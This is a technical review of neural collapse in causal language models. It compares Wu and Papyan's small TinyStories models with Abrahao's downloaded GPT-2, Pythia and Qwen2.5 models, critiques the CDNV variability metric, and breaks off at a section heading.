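# Neural collapse in causal language models: measurements across model size and training

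## Next-token prediction as classification and what neural collapse predicts

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in the last layer of a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. As training continues, the vectors that the network computes for examples of one class converge until they nearly coincide, while the centres of the different classes spread out into a regular, symmetric arrangement. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) first described the pattern in image classifiers. A causal language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The last step of its computation is the same as in an image classifier, so one can ask whether the same geometry appears.

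### From a context to token scores

The model reads the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and passes them through its layers. The last layer yields a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the context embedding, where $d$ is the width of the model. The output matrix has one row for every token $c$ in the vocabulary, and this row is the token's unembedding vector $w_c$. The score of a token is the dot product $w_c^\top h$, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities:

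$$p(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top h)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top h)}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. An image classifier's final layer works the same way, but it usually adds a constant (a bias) to each class's score, which many language models omit.

Every token in the vocabulary is therefore a class, and every position in the training text is a labelled example, with the context as the input and the next token as the label. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) applied this framing to TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They packed the stories into 229,367 chunks of 2,048 tokens. Each chunk gives 2,047 examples, because its first token has no context, for a total of about 469.5 million. The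 token that follows a position determines its class, so the class for "dog" contains contexts such as "Tom went for a walk with his", whether or not a dog has already appeared in the story. The vector that the model computes at the word "dog" itself belongs to the class of the token after it.

Write $h_i$ for the context embedding at position $i$, $y_i$ for the token that follows, and $N_c$ for the number of positions that token $c$ follows. The class mean of $c$ is

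$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} h_i$$

and the global mean, over $C$ classes, is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mu_c.$$

This is Wu and Papyan's version of the global mean, which weights every class equally, whereas Papyan and colleagues averaged over all examples. The two means are the same when all classes are the same size, but in text an average over positions lies closer to the means of "the" and the full stop than to those of rare words. Most of the statistics use the centred class means $\mu_c - \bar\mu$, whose lengths and angles depend on which global mean is subtracted.

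### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three common architectures on seven image datasets. They trained each network for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, continuing long after it had stopped making mistakes on its training images. They recorded the last-layer embeddings during training and found four regularities.

The first is variability collapse. The spread of embeddings within a class shrinks towards zero relative to the distances between classes, so each $h_i$ ends up close to its class mean.

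Next, the centred class means approach a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. They become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can have at once. Three classes are enough to draw it:

```
             class 1
                |
                |
                |
                o
              /   \
            /       \
      class 2       class 3
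```

The arrows from the centre have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is $-1/2$. Their coordinates are $(0, 1)$, $(-\sqrt{3}/2, -1/2)$ and $(\sqrt{3}/2, -1/2)$.

The general value follows from centring, which makes the class means add up to zero. If all $C$ means have length $r$ and every pair has cosine $\cos\theta$, the squared length of their sum is $Cr^2 + C(C-1)r^2\cos\theta$. Setting this to zero gives $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$. For four classes the cosine is $-1/3$, which is impossible in a plane but holds when the means are the vertices of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each further class requires one more dimension. With tens of thousands of classes, the cosine is so close to zero that the class means would be almost exactly at right angles to one another.

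The third property is self-duality, in which each class's unembedding vector comes to point in the same direction as its centred class mean. The fourth is the nearest-centre decision, in which the highest-scoring class is also the one whose mean is closest to the embedding.

These properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that once the first two hold exactly, the best possible last layer has the other two as well, and they proved it both for squared error and for cross-entropy. The link between score and distance is short enough to show. For any embedding $h$,

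$$\|h - \mu_c\|^2 = \|h - \bar\mu\|^2 - 2\,(h - \bar\mu)^\top(\mu_c - \bar\mu) + \|\mu_c - \bar\mu\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too when the centred means have equal length. The closest class mean is then the one with the largest product in the middle term. Under self-duality, that product equals the class's score up to a scale factor and an added term $\bar\mu^\top(\mu_c - \bar\mu)$, which the bias absorbs. A language model without biases cannot absorb this term, so the argument holds exactly only if the global mean is zero or orthogonal to all the centred means.

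### Embeddings as free variables

Most of the theory of why collapse happens rests on a simplification that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, introduced. The unconstrained features model drops everything below the last layer and treats the embedding of each training example as a free vector, which the optimiser may place wherever it likes while it also adjusts the unembedding vectors. For next-token prediction with weight decay (a penalty on large values), it then minimises

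$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^\top h_i)}{\sum_{c} \exp(w_c^\top h_i)} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_c \|w_c\|^2 + \sum_i \|h_i\|^2\Big)$$

over all the $w_c$ and $h_i$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Treating the embeddings as free variables is a drastic simplification, defended on the grounds that modern networks have enough parameters to give their training examples almost any embeddings. It makes the problem mathematically tractable. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved that under cross-entropy with weight decay the simplex ETFs are the only global minima, and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle with a direction along which the loss decreases. An optimiser that can escape saddles will therefore find the collapsed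 solution.

The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs. Two contexts with nearly the same meaning therefore start out no closer to each other than two unrelated ones, and the model makes no predictions about text outside the training set. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, partly addressed this limitation. They reduced the training of very deep transformers, inputs included, to an equivalent unconstrained features model and proved that the best solutions are approximately collapsed, with the approximation improving as the network gets deeper. However, their theorem describes the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

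### Four conditions and how language breaks them

Language modelling meets none of the four conditions that Wu and Papyan list as common to the theory and the image experiments: at most $d + 1$ classes, the same number of examples in each class, unambiguous labels, and training that continues past zero error towards zero loss.

The number of classes is the clearest case. TinyStories contains 29,233 different tokens, and the embeddings of Wu and Papyan's models have between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Even the widest model has more than 28 classes per dimension, while a simplex ETF allows only one more class than there are dimensions. Larger models have the same problem, with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1. So no training can produce the second property exactly, and a study of language models needs a replacement for it. *Generalized Neural Collapse for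 a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an arrangement on a sphere that maximizes the smallest distance from any one vector to the convex hull of the others (the region they span between them). This arrangement reduces to the simplex ETF when there are enough dimensions for one. The paper's main demonstration uses 100 image classes in ten dimensions, so the classes are crowded as in a vocabulary, but they are balanced and their labels are clean.

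The assumption of balanced classes fails just as badly. Papyan and colleagues cut their image datasets down where necessary to get equal classes, for example to 600 pictures per class in ImageNet. A TinyStories token has about 16,000 examples on average, but the standard deviation exceeds 32,000. Since counts can't be negative, a standard deviation twice the mean implies a few enormous classes and many small ones. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies a close relative of the unconstrained features model with two class sizes. Once the ratio of the larger size to the smaller exceeds a finite threshold, the last-layer vectors of all the small classes merge into one, and the network can no longer tell those classes apart. The paper calls this minority collapse and reports it in real networks trained on image data with seven large classes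 and three small ones, close to the calculated threshold. Token frequencies do not fall into two groups, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that imbalance can destroy the symmetry rather than just weaken it.

The same context can be followed by different tokens. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of those cases. When these four words are the whole context, the model computes the same embedding every time. That vector belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of the other continuations, so it cannot equal all of their means. A model that predicts from the phrase alone will also be wrong a quarter of the time, however long it trains. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) include this ambiguity in the theory by labelling each distinct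 context with a list of probabilities instead of a single token. The lowest possible training loss is then the entropy of those probabilities, which is above zero if any context has more than one continuation.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that long contexts are almost always unique, so in practice nearly every one has exactly one label. This applies even to the opening formula, because the stories are packed into long chunks and most openings follow the end of another story. Most of the ambiguity is therefore between contexts that are very similar but not identical, and a large enough model could remove it by memorising the text. The paper also reports that embeddings did collapse in small transformers trained on artificial languages with one label per context, given enough capacity and training time. For real text, I expect the obstacle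 to be the labels combined with the amount of training, more than the labels alone.

Papyan and colleagues counted the final phase of training as starting when a network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly (99.6% on ImageNet), and they kept training for much of the run after that. Wu and Papyan's models, which were trained for only one, three or ten passes through the stories, don't come near zero error, and neither do large language models, which seldom get more than a few passes through their data.

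### What is at stake

The theory alone, then, would not lead us to expect neural collapse in a language model. Wu and Papyan asked whether it appears anyway, at least in part, whether it increases with model size and training length, and whether models that show more of it also predict unseen text better. They also asked whether any link between collapse and better prediction remains when size and training are held fixed, since bigger models might be both more collapsed and better at prediction for unrelated reasons.

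The idea that collapse helps a network generalise comes from work on image classifiers. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy kept rising after training error had reached zero in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network. This is modest evidence, since the median gain was about a third of a percentage point, and two of the three cases where accuracy fell were on ImageNet, the largest dataset. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also reported several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on new data.

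Interpretations of incomplete collapse in language models also differ. One view is that more parameters or more training should eliminate the remaining within-class variation, so a better language model should be more collapsed. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that this variation stores information about the context, which the model needs to choose among possible next tokens. On this view, a better model need not be more collapsed, and complete collapse would discard context information that the model uses.

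## The models, texts and layers that have been measured

Most of the evidence on neural collapse in language models comes from two studies. Wu and Papyan trained many small models, so they could choose the size and the amount of training. Abrahao downloaded models that other organisations had trained, and these are larger and closer to the models in practical use.

### The TinyStories grid

Wu and Papyan's models follow GPT-Neo, an openly released architecture in the style of GPT-3. Six widths (64, 128, 256, 512, 768 and 1,024) and five depths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers) give 30 architectures, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Wu and Papyan trained each architecture for 1, 3 and 10 epochs (passes through the training stories) and with two strengths of weight decay. The weaker setting, 0.0005, comes from earlier work on neural collapse, and the stronger, 0.1, comes from GPT-3.

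In this grid, the parameter count mostly reflects width. The output matrix has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary, including some 21,000 that never occur in the stories. At width 64, these rows account for 3.2 million of the smallest model's 3.4 million parameters, and going from 1 layer to 12 adds only about a sixth to the total. Increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 in a one-layer model multiplies the total by almost 20. The totals add up only if each model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Each unembedding vector then also serves as an input embedding, which could affect how closely it can align with a class mean.

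Wu and Papyan lowered the batch size from 16 chunks of text for the one-layer models to 4 for the twelve-layer models so that every model would fit on a single graphics processor. If each batch produces one weight update, a twelve-layer model gets about 57,000 updates per epoch and a one-layer model about 14,000. Differences between shallow and deep models could therefore come partly from the number of updates.

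The paper's overview figure shows 230 models but doesn't list them. The text describes a grid of 30 architectures, three training lengths and two weight decays, which makes 180. The appendix plots show 1, 3 and 10 epochs for the weaker decay but 1, 6 and 10 for the stronger, so the grid differs from that description. Wu and Papyan also say they trained multiple copies of the same models. Seven combinations of length and decay for each architecture would make 210, and the 20 extra models of the seed experiment described below would bring the total to 230, but this is a guess. The breakdown matters because near-copies of one model would count as separate points in any correlation across the 230. The result files in the paper's code repository should show which models were included.

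### Collecting the means and variances

Variance is measured from the mean, so Wu and Papyan ran every trained model over the training stories twice. The first pass computed the class means. The second computed all the embeddings again and added up their squared distances from those means. Storing the embeddings instead of recomputing them would take about 1.9 terabytes for a model of width 1,024, at four bytes per number, whereas the class means fit in 120 megabytes. Each pass took up to six hours.

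The means and variances therefore come from text the models had trained on. For nearest-centre agreement, Wu and Papyan kept the class means from the training stories but compared the two predictions on the 21,990 validation stories. They measured performance only by cross-entropy loss on those validation stories, and did not test downstream tasks such as answering questions.

### Why children's stories

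Wu and Papyan considered WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles that comes in two sizes. The smaller, WikiText-2, has 27,000 distinct tokens, almost as many as the 29,000 in TinyStories, but only about 34,000 rows of training data, compared with TinyStories' 2.1 million stories. In a small trial, models trained on WikiText-2 were brittle and overfitted. WikiText-103 is comparable in size to TinyStories but has about 44,000 distinct tokens and covers a far wider range of subjects, and small models trained on it struggled to write coherent sentences.

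TinyStories uses roughly 1,500 words that a child would know, so even small models learn to write such stories well, and most tokens have many examples. Wu and Papyan also expected the stories' regular form to reduce noise in the clusters and let small models show clear trends towards collapse. The dataset is a sensible choice for a first study, but it favours collapse, so the amount measured on it is a poor guide to the amount in ordinary text, where a token has more uses and appears in more varied contexts.

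### Twenty-one models that differ in shuffling

To look for a link between collapse and validation loss at a fixed size and training length, Wu and Papyan trained 20 more copies of a two-layer model of width 768, each with a different random seed for the order of the training data. Including the original, there are 21 models, all trained for one epoch with the weaker weight decay.

They then used a permutation test to check each correlation between a collapse statistic and validation loss. The test randomly reassigned the losses among the models 10,000 times and counted how often this produced a correlation as strong as the real one.

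The paper's introduction mentions different seeds for both initialisation and shuffling, but the methods section mentions only shuffling. If all 21 models started from the same weights, they probably vary less than independent runs would. Wu and Papyan caution that results from a single small, briefly trained architecture may not apply to larger models.

### Fourteen downloaded models

Abrahao measured 14 models from three families: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), seven of EleutherAI's Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion) and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 3 billion). EleutherAI, a research group, built Pythia for studying training.

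Abrahao ran the 14 models over WikiText-103 in sequences of 512 tokens. Wu and Papyan's problem with this text does not arise for models already trained on a large corpus. For every token type that occurred at least 50 times as the next token, Abrahao recorded the number of occurrences, the mean vector and the variance. The validation split is short, and only 503 to 559 token types met the threshold, depending on the tokenizer. A larger run, reported for eight of the models, used 50,000 sequences from the training split (about 25.6 million positions) and covered 24,403 to 26,413 types.

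In the small run, every model except Pythia-70M has more dimensions than the validation sample has token types. This removes one of the usual obstacles to neural collapse, because the class means of those types could in principle form a simplex ETF. Each model still has to separate its whole vocabulary, but measurements on the sample leave out most of the resulting crowding. The larger run has about 48 token types per dimension in the narrowest Pythia model and 6 in the widest.

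"Training part" is WikiText's own label, and the models did not necessarily train on it. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, includes English Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training data. The same articles may therefore have been in one family's training data but not the other's. To check the choice of corpus, Abrahao repeated the analysis on a sample of the Pile for four models: the smallest GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

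The vectors come from layer $L-1$, the second-to-last. They are not context embeddings in the strict sense, because another layer transforms them before the model takes dot products with the unembedding vectors. Abrahao recomputed the variances at the final layer for the same four models. In GPT-2, a few dimensions with extreme values dominate that layer, so any statistic based on squared distances will mostly reflect those dimensions.

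### Tokens and categories

Abrahao also groups the tokens into categories and asks how much of the variance lies at each level. Let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$, now from layer $L-1$, and let $\sigma_c^2$ be the mean squared distance of token $c$'s vectors from their class mean $\mu_c$. Token $c$ comes next at $N_c$ positions and belongs to category $k(c)$. Category $k$ covers $M_k$ positions and has mean $m_k$, and $m$ is the mean over all positions. Then

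$$\sum_i \|h_i - m\|^2 = \sum_c N_c\,\sigma_c^2 + \sum_c N_c\,\|\mu_c - m_{k(c)}\|^2 + \sum_k M_k\,\|m_k - m\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the spread among contexts with the same next token. The second, which Abrahao calls token identity, is the spread among the class means of tokens in the same category. The third is the spread among categories. Dividing each term by the left-hand side gives three variance shares that add up to one. The shares have no units, so they can be compared between models of different widths.

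A large spread within categories of tokens is not evidence against collapse at the level of individual tokens, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose that "dog" and "cat" form a category, that the contexts before "dog" lie at 1 and 3, and that those before "cat" lie at 5 and 7. The class means are 2 and 6, and the category mean is 4. The variance within each token is 1, but the variance within the category is 5, because the distance between the class means adds 4. If the contexts collapse completely onto their class means, the variance within each token falls to 0, but the variance within the category falls only to 4. It could reach 0 only if "dog" and "cat" had the same mean, and the model could then no longer use context to choose between them.

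Abrahao forms most of the categories by sorting the class means into 10, 20 or 50 groups with k-means, an algorithm that chooses groups so that each point lies close to its group's centre. The groupings are fairly stable, with runs from different random starts agreeing at an adjusted Rand index of 0.76, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

K-means builds its groups from the same vectors whose spread Abrahao then measures, and it will find compact groups in almost any set of points. Abrahao also groups by part of speech, which avoids this circularity because it does not depend on the model. Some tests add a third grouping, by 25 broad categories of meaning from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English.

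### Checkpoints from two training runs

Seeing when a structure appeared requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developers of Pythia and of OLMo-2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, published theirs, and Abrahao computed the variance shares at each one. The k-means categories come from the final checkpoint and stay fixed, so a change in the shares cannot come from regrouping the tokens. Unlike part-of-speech categories, these k-means categories favour the end of training, since an early checkpoint may have grouped tokens differently.

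In Abrahao's analysis, the Pythia series covers six model sizes from the first few training steps to step 143,000, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. The early checkpoints are close together. The series omits a seventh size, Pythia-2.8B, because of a loading error. Abrahao requested eight checkpoints by their version labels, but the software returned the final model each time without a warning. The shares were identical across all eight, which revealed the error. Pythia-2.8B is still included among the 14 finished models, since those measurements use the final weights.

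For OLMo-2, Abrahao downloaded each checkpoint into a separate directory and computed a fingerprint of its weights. All 14 fingerprints were different. The Pythia data are older than this safeguard, and Abrahao screened them only by checking that the shares change over training. This check would expose a series of identical models but could miss a single wrong checkpoint.

The OLMo-2 series, from a model with about 1 billion parameters, served as a test of the pattern in the Pythia data. Before processing any OLMo-2 checkpoint beyond the untrained model, Abrahao fixed four criteria in the analysis script:

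- The between-category share is higher at about 1 billion training tokens than in the untrained model and than at 21 to 42 billion tokens.
- That share later reaches a minimum and then partly recovers.
- The within-token share falls early and rises again.
- The variance within categories, relative to the squared distance between their means, is lowest early in training and ends at least 1.3 times as high.

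Fixing the thresholds in advance makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the data afterwards. The series has no checkpoint between the start of training and step 300, so it cannot be used to test when changes occur within that interval. It also covers only one model.

### What the differences rule out

| | Wu and Papyan | Abrahao |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained for the study, 3.4M to 205M parameters | Downloaded, 70M to 6.9B parameters |
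| Text | The models' own training stories | WikiText-103, familiar to some models and possibly new to others |
| Layer | Last | One before the last |
| Level | Tokens | Tokens and categories |
| Weighting | Every token type counts equally | Frequent tokens count more |

Only the trained grid can separate the effects of width, depth, training length and weight decay, although the problem with batch sizes still applies. Downloaded models differ in several of these at once, and models from different families also differ in training data and tokenizer, so a trend with size across the 14 models could come from any of these differences. The grid covers less than a hundredfold range of sizes and one unusually simple kind of text, so extending its trends to billions of parameters is extrapolation.

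Neural collapse in its original sense concerns training examples, so Abrahao's measurements on WikiText-103 are limited evidence about it. A model might collapse the contexts it trained on and still spread out new ones, and variance on WikiText-103 would not reveal this. Measuring at layer $L-1$ is also a limitation, because variation there could disappear in the last layer, and the unembedding vectors never multiply class means from layer $L-1$. Self-duality and nearest-centre agreement need last-layer embeddings, so Wu and Papyan's grid is the better source for both.

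Weighting can change a result even when the models and the text are the same. Wu and Papyan average many of their statistics over all 427 million pairs of token types, so a pair of rare words counts as much as "the" and "and". Abrahao weights the variance of each token by its number of occurrences, so a few very common tokens have a large influence. If rare and common tokens collapse to different degrees, the two averages will differ. Opposite trends in the two studies would not necessarily contradict each other, and attributing them to any one difference in design would require further measurements.

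Neither study includes instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, or models close in size to today's frontier systems. Wu and Papyan consider measurement on the full training data too expensive for most frontier models and suggest using a small sample of similar text. Such a sample would contain few or no examples of most rare tokens, so it could give reliable class means only for common tokens.

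## Spread of contexts that share a next token

Within-class variability is always measured relative to some distance, because a spread of 1 around each class mean is small if the means are 100 apart and large if they are 2 apart. In language models, whether bigger models look more collapsed depends largely on which distance is used.

### Two versions of the ratio

As before, $\sigma_c^2$ is the mean squared distance of token $c$'s context embeddings from their class mean $\mu_c$. The standard class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) of two tokens is

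$$V_0(c, c') = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2},$$

which is the average of the two variances divided by the squared distance between the means. It reaches zero when both classes have collapsed. Wu and Papyan took this ratio from work by Tomer Galanti and colleagues on transfer learning, but they divide it by a further power $k$ of the distance:

$$V_k(c, c') = \frac{V_0(c, c')}{\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^k}.$$

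They use $k = 2$, so the distance enters to the fourth power.

Wu and Papyan's reason is that some pairs of tokens are much easier to confuse than others. Suppose every token has a variance of 1. The standard formula gives a score of 1 to a pair whose means are 1 apart and 0.01 to a pair whose means are 10 apart. With $k = 2$ the scores are 1 and 0.0001, so the average over all pairs depends even more on the pairs that lie close together. They found this useful with so many classes of such different sizes.

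### Results on TinyStories

In the TinyStories grid, the $k = 2$ CDNV falls as models get wider and, less steeply, as they get deeper. It also falls with stronger weight decay and with longer training, up to about six epochs. Wu and Papyan had earlier trained models without weight decay and got results very similar to those with the weaker setting, so the weight decay comparison is between substantial regularisation and almost none.

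Wu and Papyan plot the natural logarithm of the CDNV. The marks on the axes give its approximate range across the 30 architectures:

| Training | Weaker decay | Stronger decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | −2 to −6 | −2 to −6 |
| Between 1 and 10 epochs | −4 to −8 | −5 to −8 |
| 10 epochs | −5 to −8 | −6 to −8 |

One unit on this scale is a factor of 2.7, and the range from −2 to −8 is a factor of about 400. The architectures differ by about four units after one epoch but only two or three after ten, because CDNV falls most with further training in the models where it starts highest.

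The six-epoch limit is less certain than the general trend, because Wu and Papyan list the grid's training lengths as 1, 3 and 10 epochs. The effect of depth is also uncertain. The deeper models probably received more weight updates, which would tend to lower their CDNV, so depth by itself may matter even less than the plots suggest.

### First names and rare tokens

For one of the largest models, with 12 layers, width 1,024 and ten epochs of training, Wu and Papyan list the CDNV of 38 English first names. The average over all tokens is 0.000177, and most of the names lie between 0.00006 and 0.00012:

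| Token | CDNV ($k = 2$) | Relative to the average token |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | 0.000063 | 0.36 |
| Sarah | 0.000079 | 0.45 |
| John | 0.000108 | 0.61 |
| Tim | 0.000164 | 0.93 |
| Anna | 0.000175 | 0.99 |

Wu and Papyan suggest that names score low because they are distinct from one another and seldom occur in the same contexts as other words. This is plausible, but the differences are small for a statistic that depends on the fourth power of distance. A 19% increase in distance is enough to halve the $k = 2$ CDNV, since $2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$.

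Another possible explanation is the tokenizer, which uses one token for a word together with the space before it and a different token for the same word without the space. The token numbers in the list are for the forms without a space, which occur mainly at the start of a line or straight after an opening quotation mark. The range of contexts is narrower there than in the middle of a sentence, so these tokens might have a low variance even if names in general did not.

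Rarity could also affect the measurements. "Tim" and "Anna" are stock characters in TinyStories, and most of the other names are less common. With $N$ examples of a token, the measured variance is on average $(1 - 1/N)$ times the true variance $\sigma^2$, because the class mean is computed from the same examples. A token that occurs once therefore has a measured variance of zero. Error in the class means also increases the squared distance between two measured means, on average by $\sigma^2/N$ for each token.

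To see how large the combined effect can be, take two tokens with the same true mean, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and $N$ examples each. Their true CDNV is infinite, since the distance is zero. Dividing the expected measured variance by the expected squared distance gives

$$\frac{(1 - 1/N)\,\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2/N} = \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

When two classes have only two examples each, the standard CDNV comes out near 0.5 even if nothing separates them. This bias shrinks quickly as the number of examples grows, but Wu and Papyan weight every pair of classes equally, so very rare tokens can make the whole vocabulary look more collapsed than it is. Rare tokens are unlikely to explain why CDNV falls as width increases, because every model in the grid has the same token counts.

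### Why the extra distance matters

Multiply every context embedding by a number $s$. The class means are then $s$ times as far apart and the variances are $s^2$ times as large. The standard CDNV stays the same:

$$\frac{s^2\sigma_c^2 + s^2\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,s^2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|^2} = V_0(c, c').$$

The version with $k = 2$ has one more squared distance in its denominator, which contributes an uncancelled factor of $s^2$, so its value becomes $V_2(c, c')/s^2$.

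In the earlier example, the contexts before "dog" lie at 1 and 3 and those before "cat" lie at 5 and 7, so each token's contexts have variance 1 and the means are 4 apart. The standard CDNV is $1/16$, or 0.0625, and the $k = 2$ version is $1/256$, or about 0.004. Multiplying all positions by 10 doesn't change how much the two classes overlap, and the standard CDNV stays at 0.0625, but the $k = 2$ version drops to about 0.00004.

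Such a change of scale also leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged if the unembedding vectors shrink by the same factor $s$, because every dot product $w_c^\top h$ keeps its value. Rescaling can therefore make the $k = 2$ CDNV arbitrarily small without changing the model's predictions.

This problem arises in practice, because class means in the Wu and Papyan grid also grow longer with width and training. Judging by the axis marks, the natural logarithm of their average length rises from about 2 to about 4 across the grid, so the logarithm of the squared length rises by about 4. If the distances between class means grow in proportion to their lengths, this growth accounts for about four of the six log units by which the $k = 2$ CDNV falls. The remaining two units would be a sevenfold fall in the standard CDNV, instead of the published factor of 400.

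For the models trained for ten epochs with weaker decay, the same calculation leaves a drop of about one unit between the smallest and the largest architecture, which is within the error of reading values off an axis. The estimate also relies on an average over pairs and assumes that all distances grew alike, so it can indicate the size of the problem but cannot replace a measurement.

An earlier version of the paper gives some further support for the direction of the trend. It defines the CDNV with the standard formula, and Wu and Papyan report there too that the CDNV falls with width, depth and training. If the plotted values followed the printed formulas, larger TinyStories models are more collapsed by either definition. How much the standard CDNV falls is unknown, but anyone with the saved class means and variances could compute it without running the models again.

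Multiplying the $k = 2$ CDNV by the average squared distance over all pairs would remove this dependence on scale, because the factors of $s^2$ would cancel. The relative weights within a model would stay the same, so the measure would still emphasise confusable pairs.

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, propose an index that keeps its value under any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings. Stretching the embeddings along a single direction changes the standard CDNV, even though the unembedding vectors could compensate and leave the predictions unchanged. The difference matters for models such as GPT-2, whose last layer has a few dominant dimensions. Neither Wu and Papyan nor Abrahao reports this index.

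### A withdrawn scaling result

An earlier manuscript by Abrahao also used the $k = 2$ version, but for categories of tokens instead of single tokens. The variance within categories appeared to improve 145-fold with size in the Pythia family, and ranking the models by this variance gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how well they predicted text. Abrahao withdrew the manuscript before review, after an internal audit found that the metric had produced the trend.

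According to the audit, a factor of 64 came from the difference in width between the smallest and largest models, since $(4096/512)^2 = 64$. That would leave an improvement of only 2.3 times. The factor due to width depends on how embedding length grows with width. If length grows in proportion to width, the largest model's embeddings are eight times as long, which reduces its $k = 2$ CDNV by a factor of 64. If each coordinate keeps its typical size, length grows with the square root of width and the factor is 8.

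This uncertainty hardly matters, because the 145-fold improvement disappears once the extra distance is removed. Under the standard formula, the category-level CDNV is 4.62 in the smallest Pythia model and 8.05 in the largest. Its rank correlation with size over the seven models is +0.64, where a positive value means that larger models are less collapsed. With only seven models, this is weak evidence of a reversal.

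The earlier manuscript included a control for the effects of k-means, in which Abrahao grouped the tokens by part of speech and again found an improvement with size. But the control used the same faulty metric. Under the standard formula, the rank correlation for parts of speech is +0.46 in Pythia and +1.0 in Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 value comes from three models, which would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

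The audit covers categories of tokens in downloaded models, measured one layer before the last. Wu and Papyan measured single tokens at the last layer in their TinyStories work, so the audit is not a re-analysis of their results. But it does show that in real data, the extra squared distance can produce a large trend with model size when the standard ratio has none.

### Shares of the total variance

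Abrahao replaces the withdrawn metric with the three variance shares introduced above: context (the spread within each token), token identity and category. Scaling the embeddings by $s$ multiplies each part of the variance and the total by $s^2$, so the shares do not change.

An example with two categories shows what strong clustering would look like. "Dog" stays at 1 and 3 and "cat" at 5 and 7, and a second category, verbs, has "ran" at 11 and 13 and "sat" at 15 and 17. The category means are 4 and 14, and the overall mean is 9. The eight squared distances from 9 add up to 240. Differences between contexts with the same next token contribute 8 of this (3%), differences between tokens in the same category contribute 32 (13%), and the difference between the categories contributes 200 (83%).

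Trained language models have almost the opposite distribution. Abrahao found that context accounts for 79 to 91% of the variance, token identity for 4 to 13% and category for 4 to 12%, with GPT-2 XL as the one exception among the 14 models. The table lists the shares for eight of them with ten k-means categories, together with the standard CDNV between categories:

| Model | Context | Token identity | Category | Standard CDNV |
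|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.62 |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 9.41 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.05 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 9.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 4.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.08 |

Only the context share bears on neural collapse at the level of tokens. It does not depend on the categories, since regrouping the tokens only moves variance between the other two shares. Complete collapse would reduce the context share to zero, so these models are very far from complete collapse, at least on WikiText-103 and at this layer.

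GPT-2 XL has the lowest CDNV in the table, but Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case rather than the most collapsed model, because its category means lie almost on a single line. When one direction contains much of the variance, distances along it can make the categories look well separated even if the groups are no tighter overall.

Categories can also be separate when the CDNV is above 1. In Pythia-70M the average variance is 4.62 times the squared distance between category means, but it is spread over 512 dimensions. If it were spread evenly, the variance along the line between two means would be only $4.62/512$ of the squared distance, and the means would be more than ten standard deviations apart. Real variance is not spread evenly, and the true separation could be much smaller. The calculation only shows that a model can have large within-class variance and still distinguish classes,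 because its output layer can give little weight to directions that do not help separate them.

### No consistent trend with size

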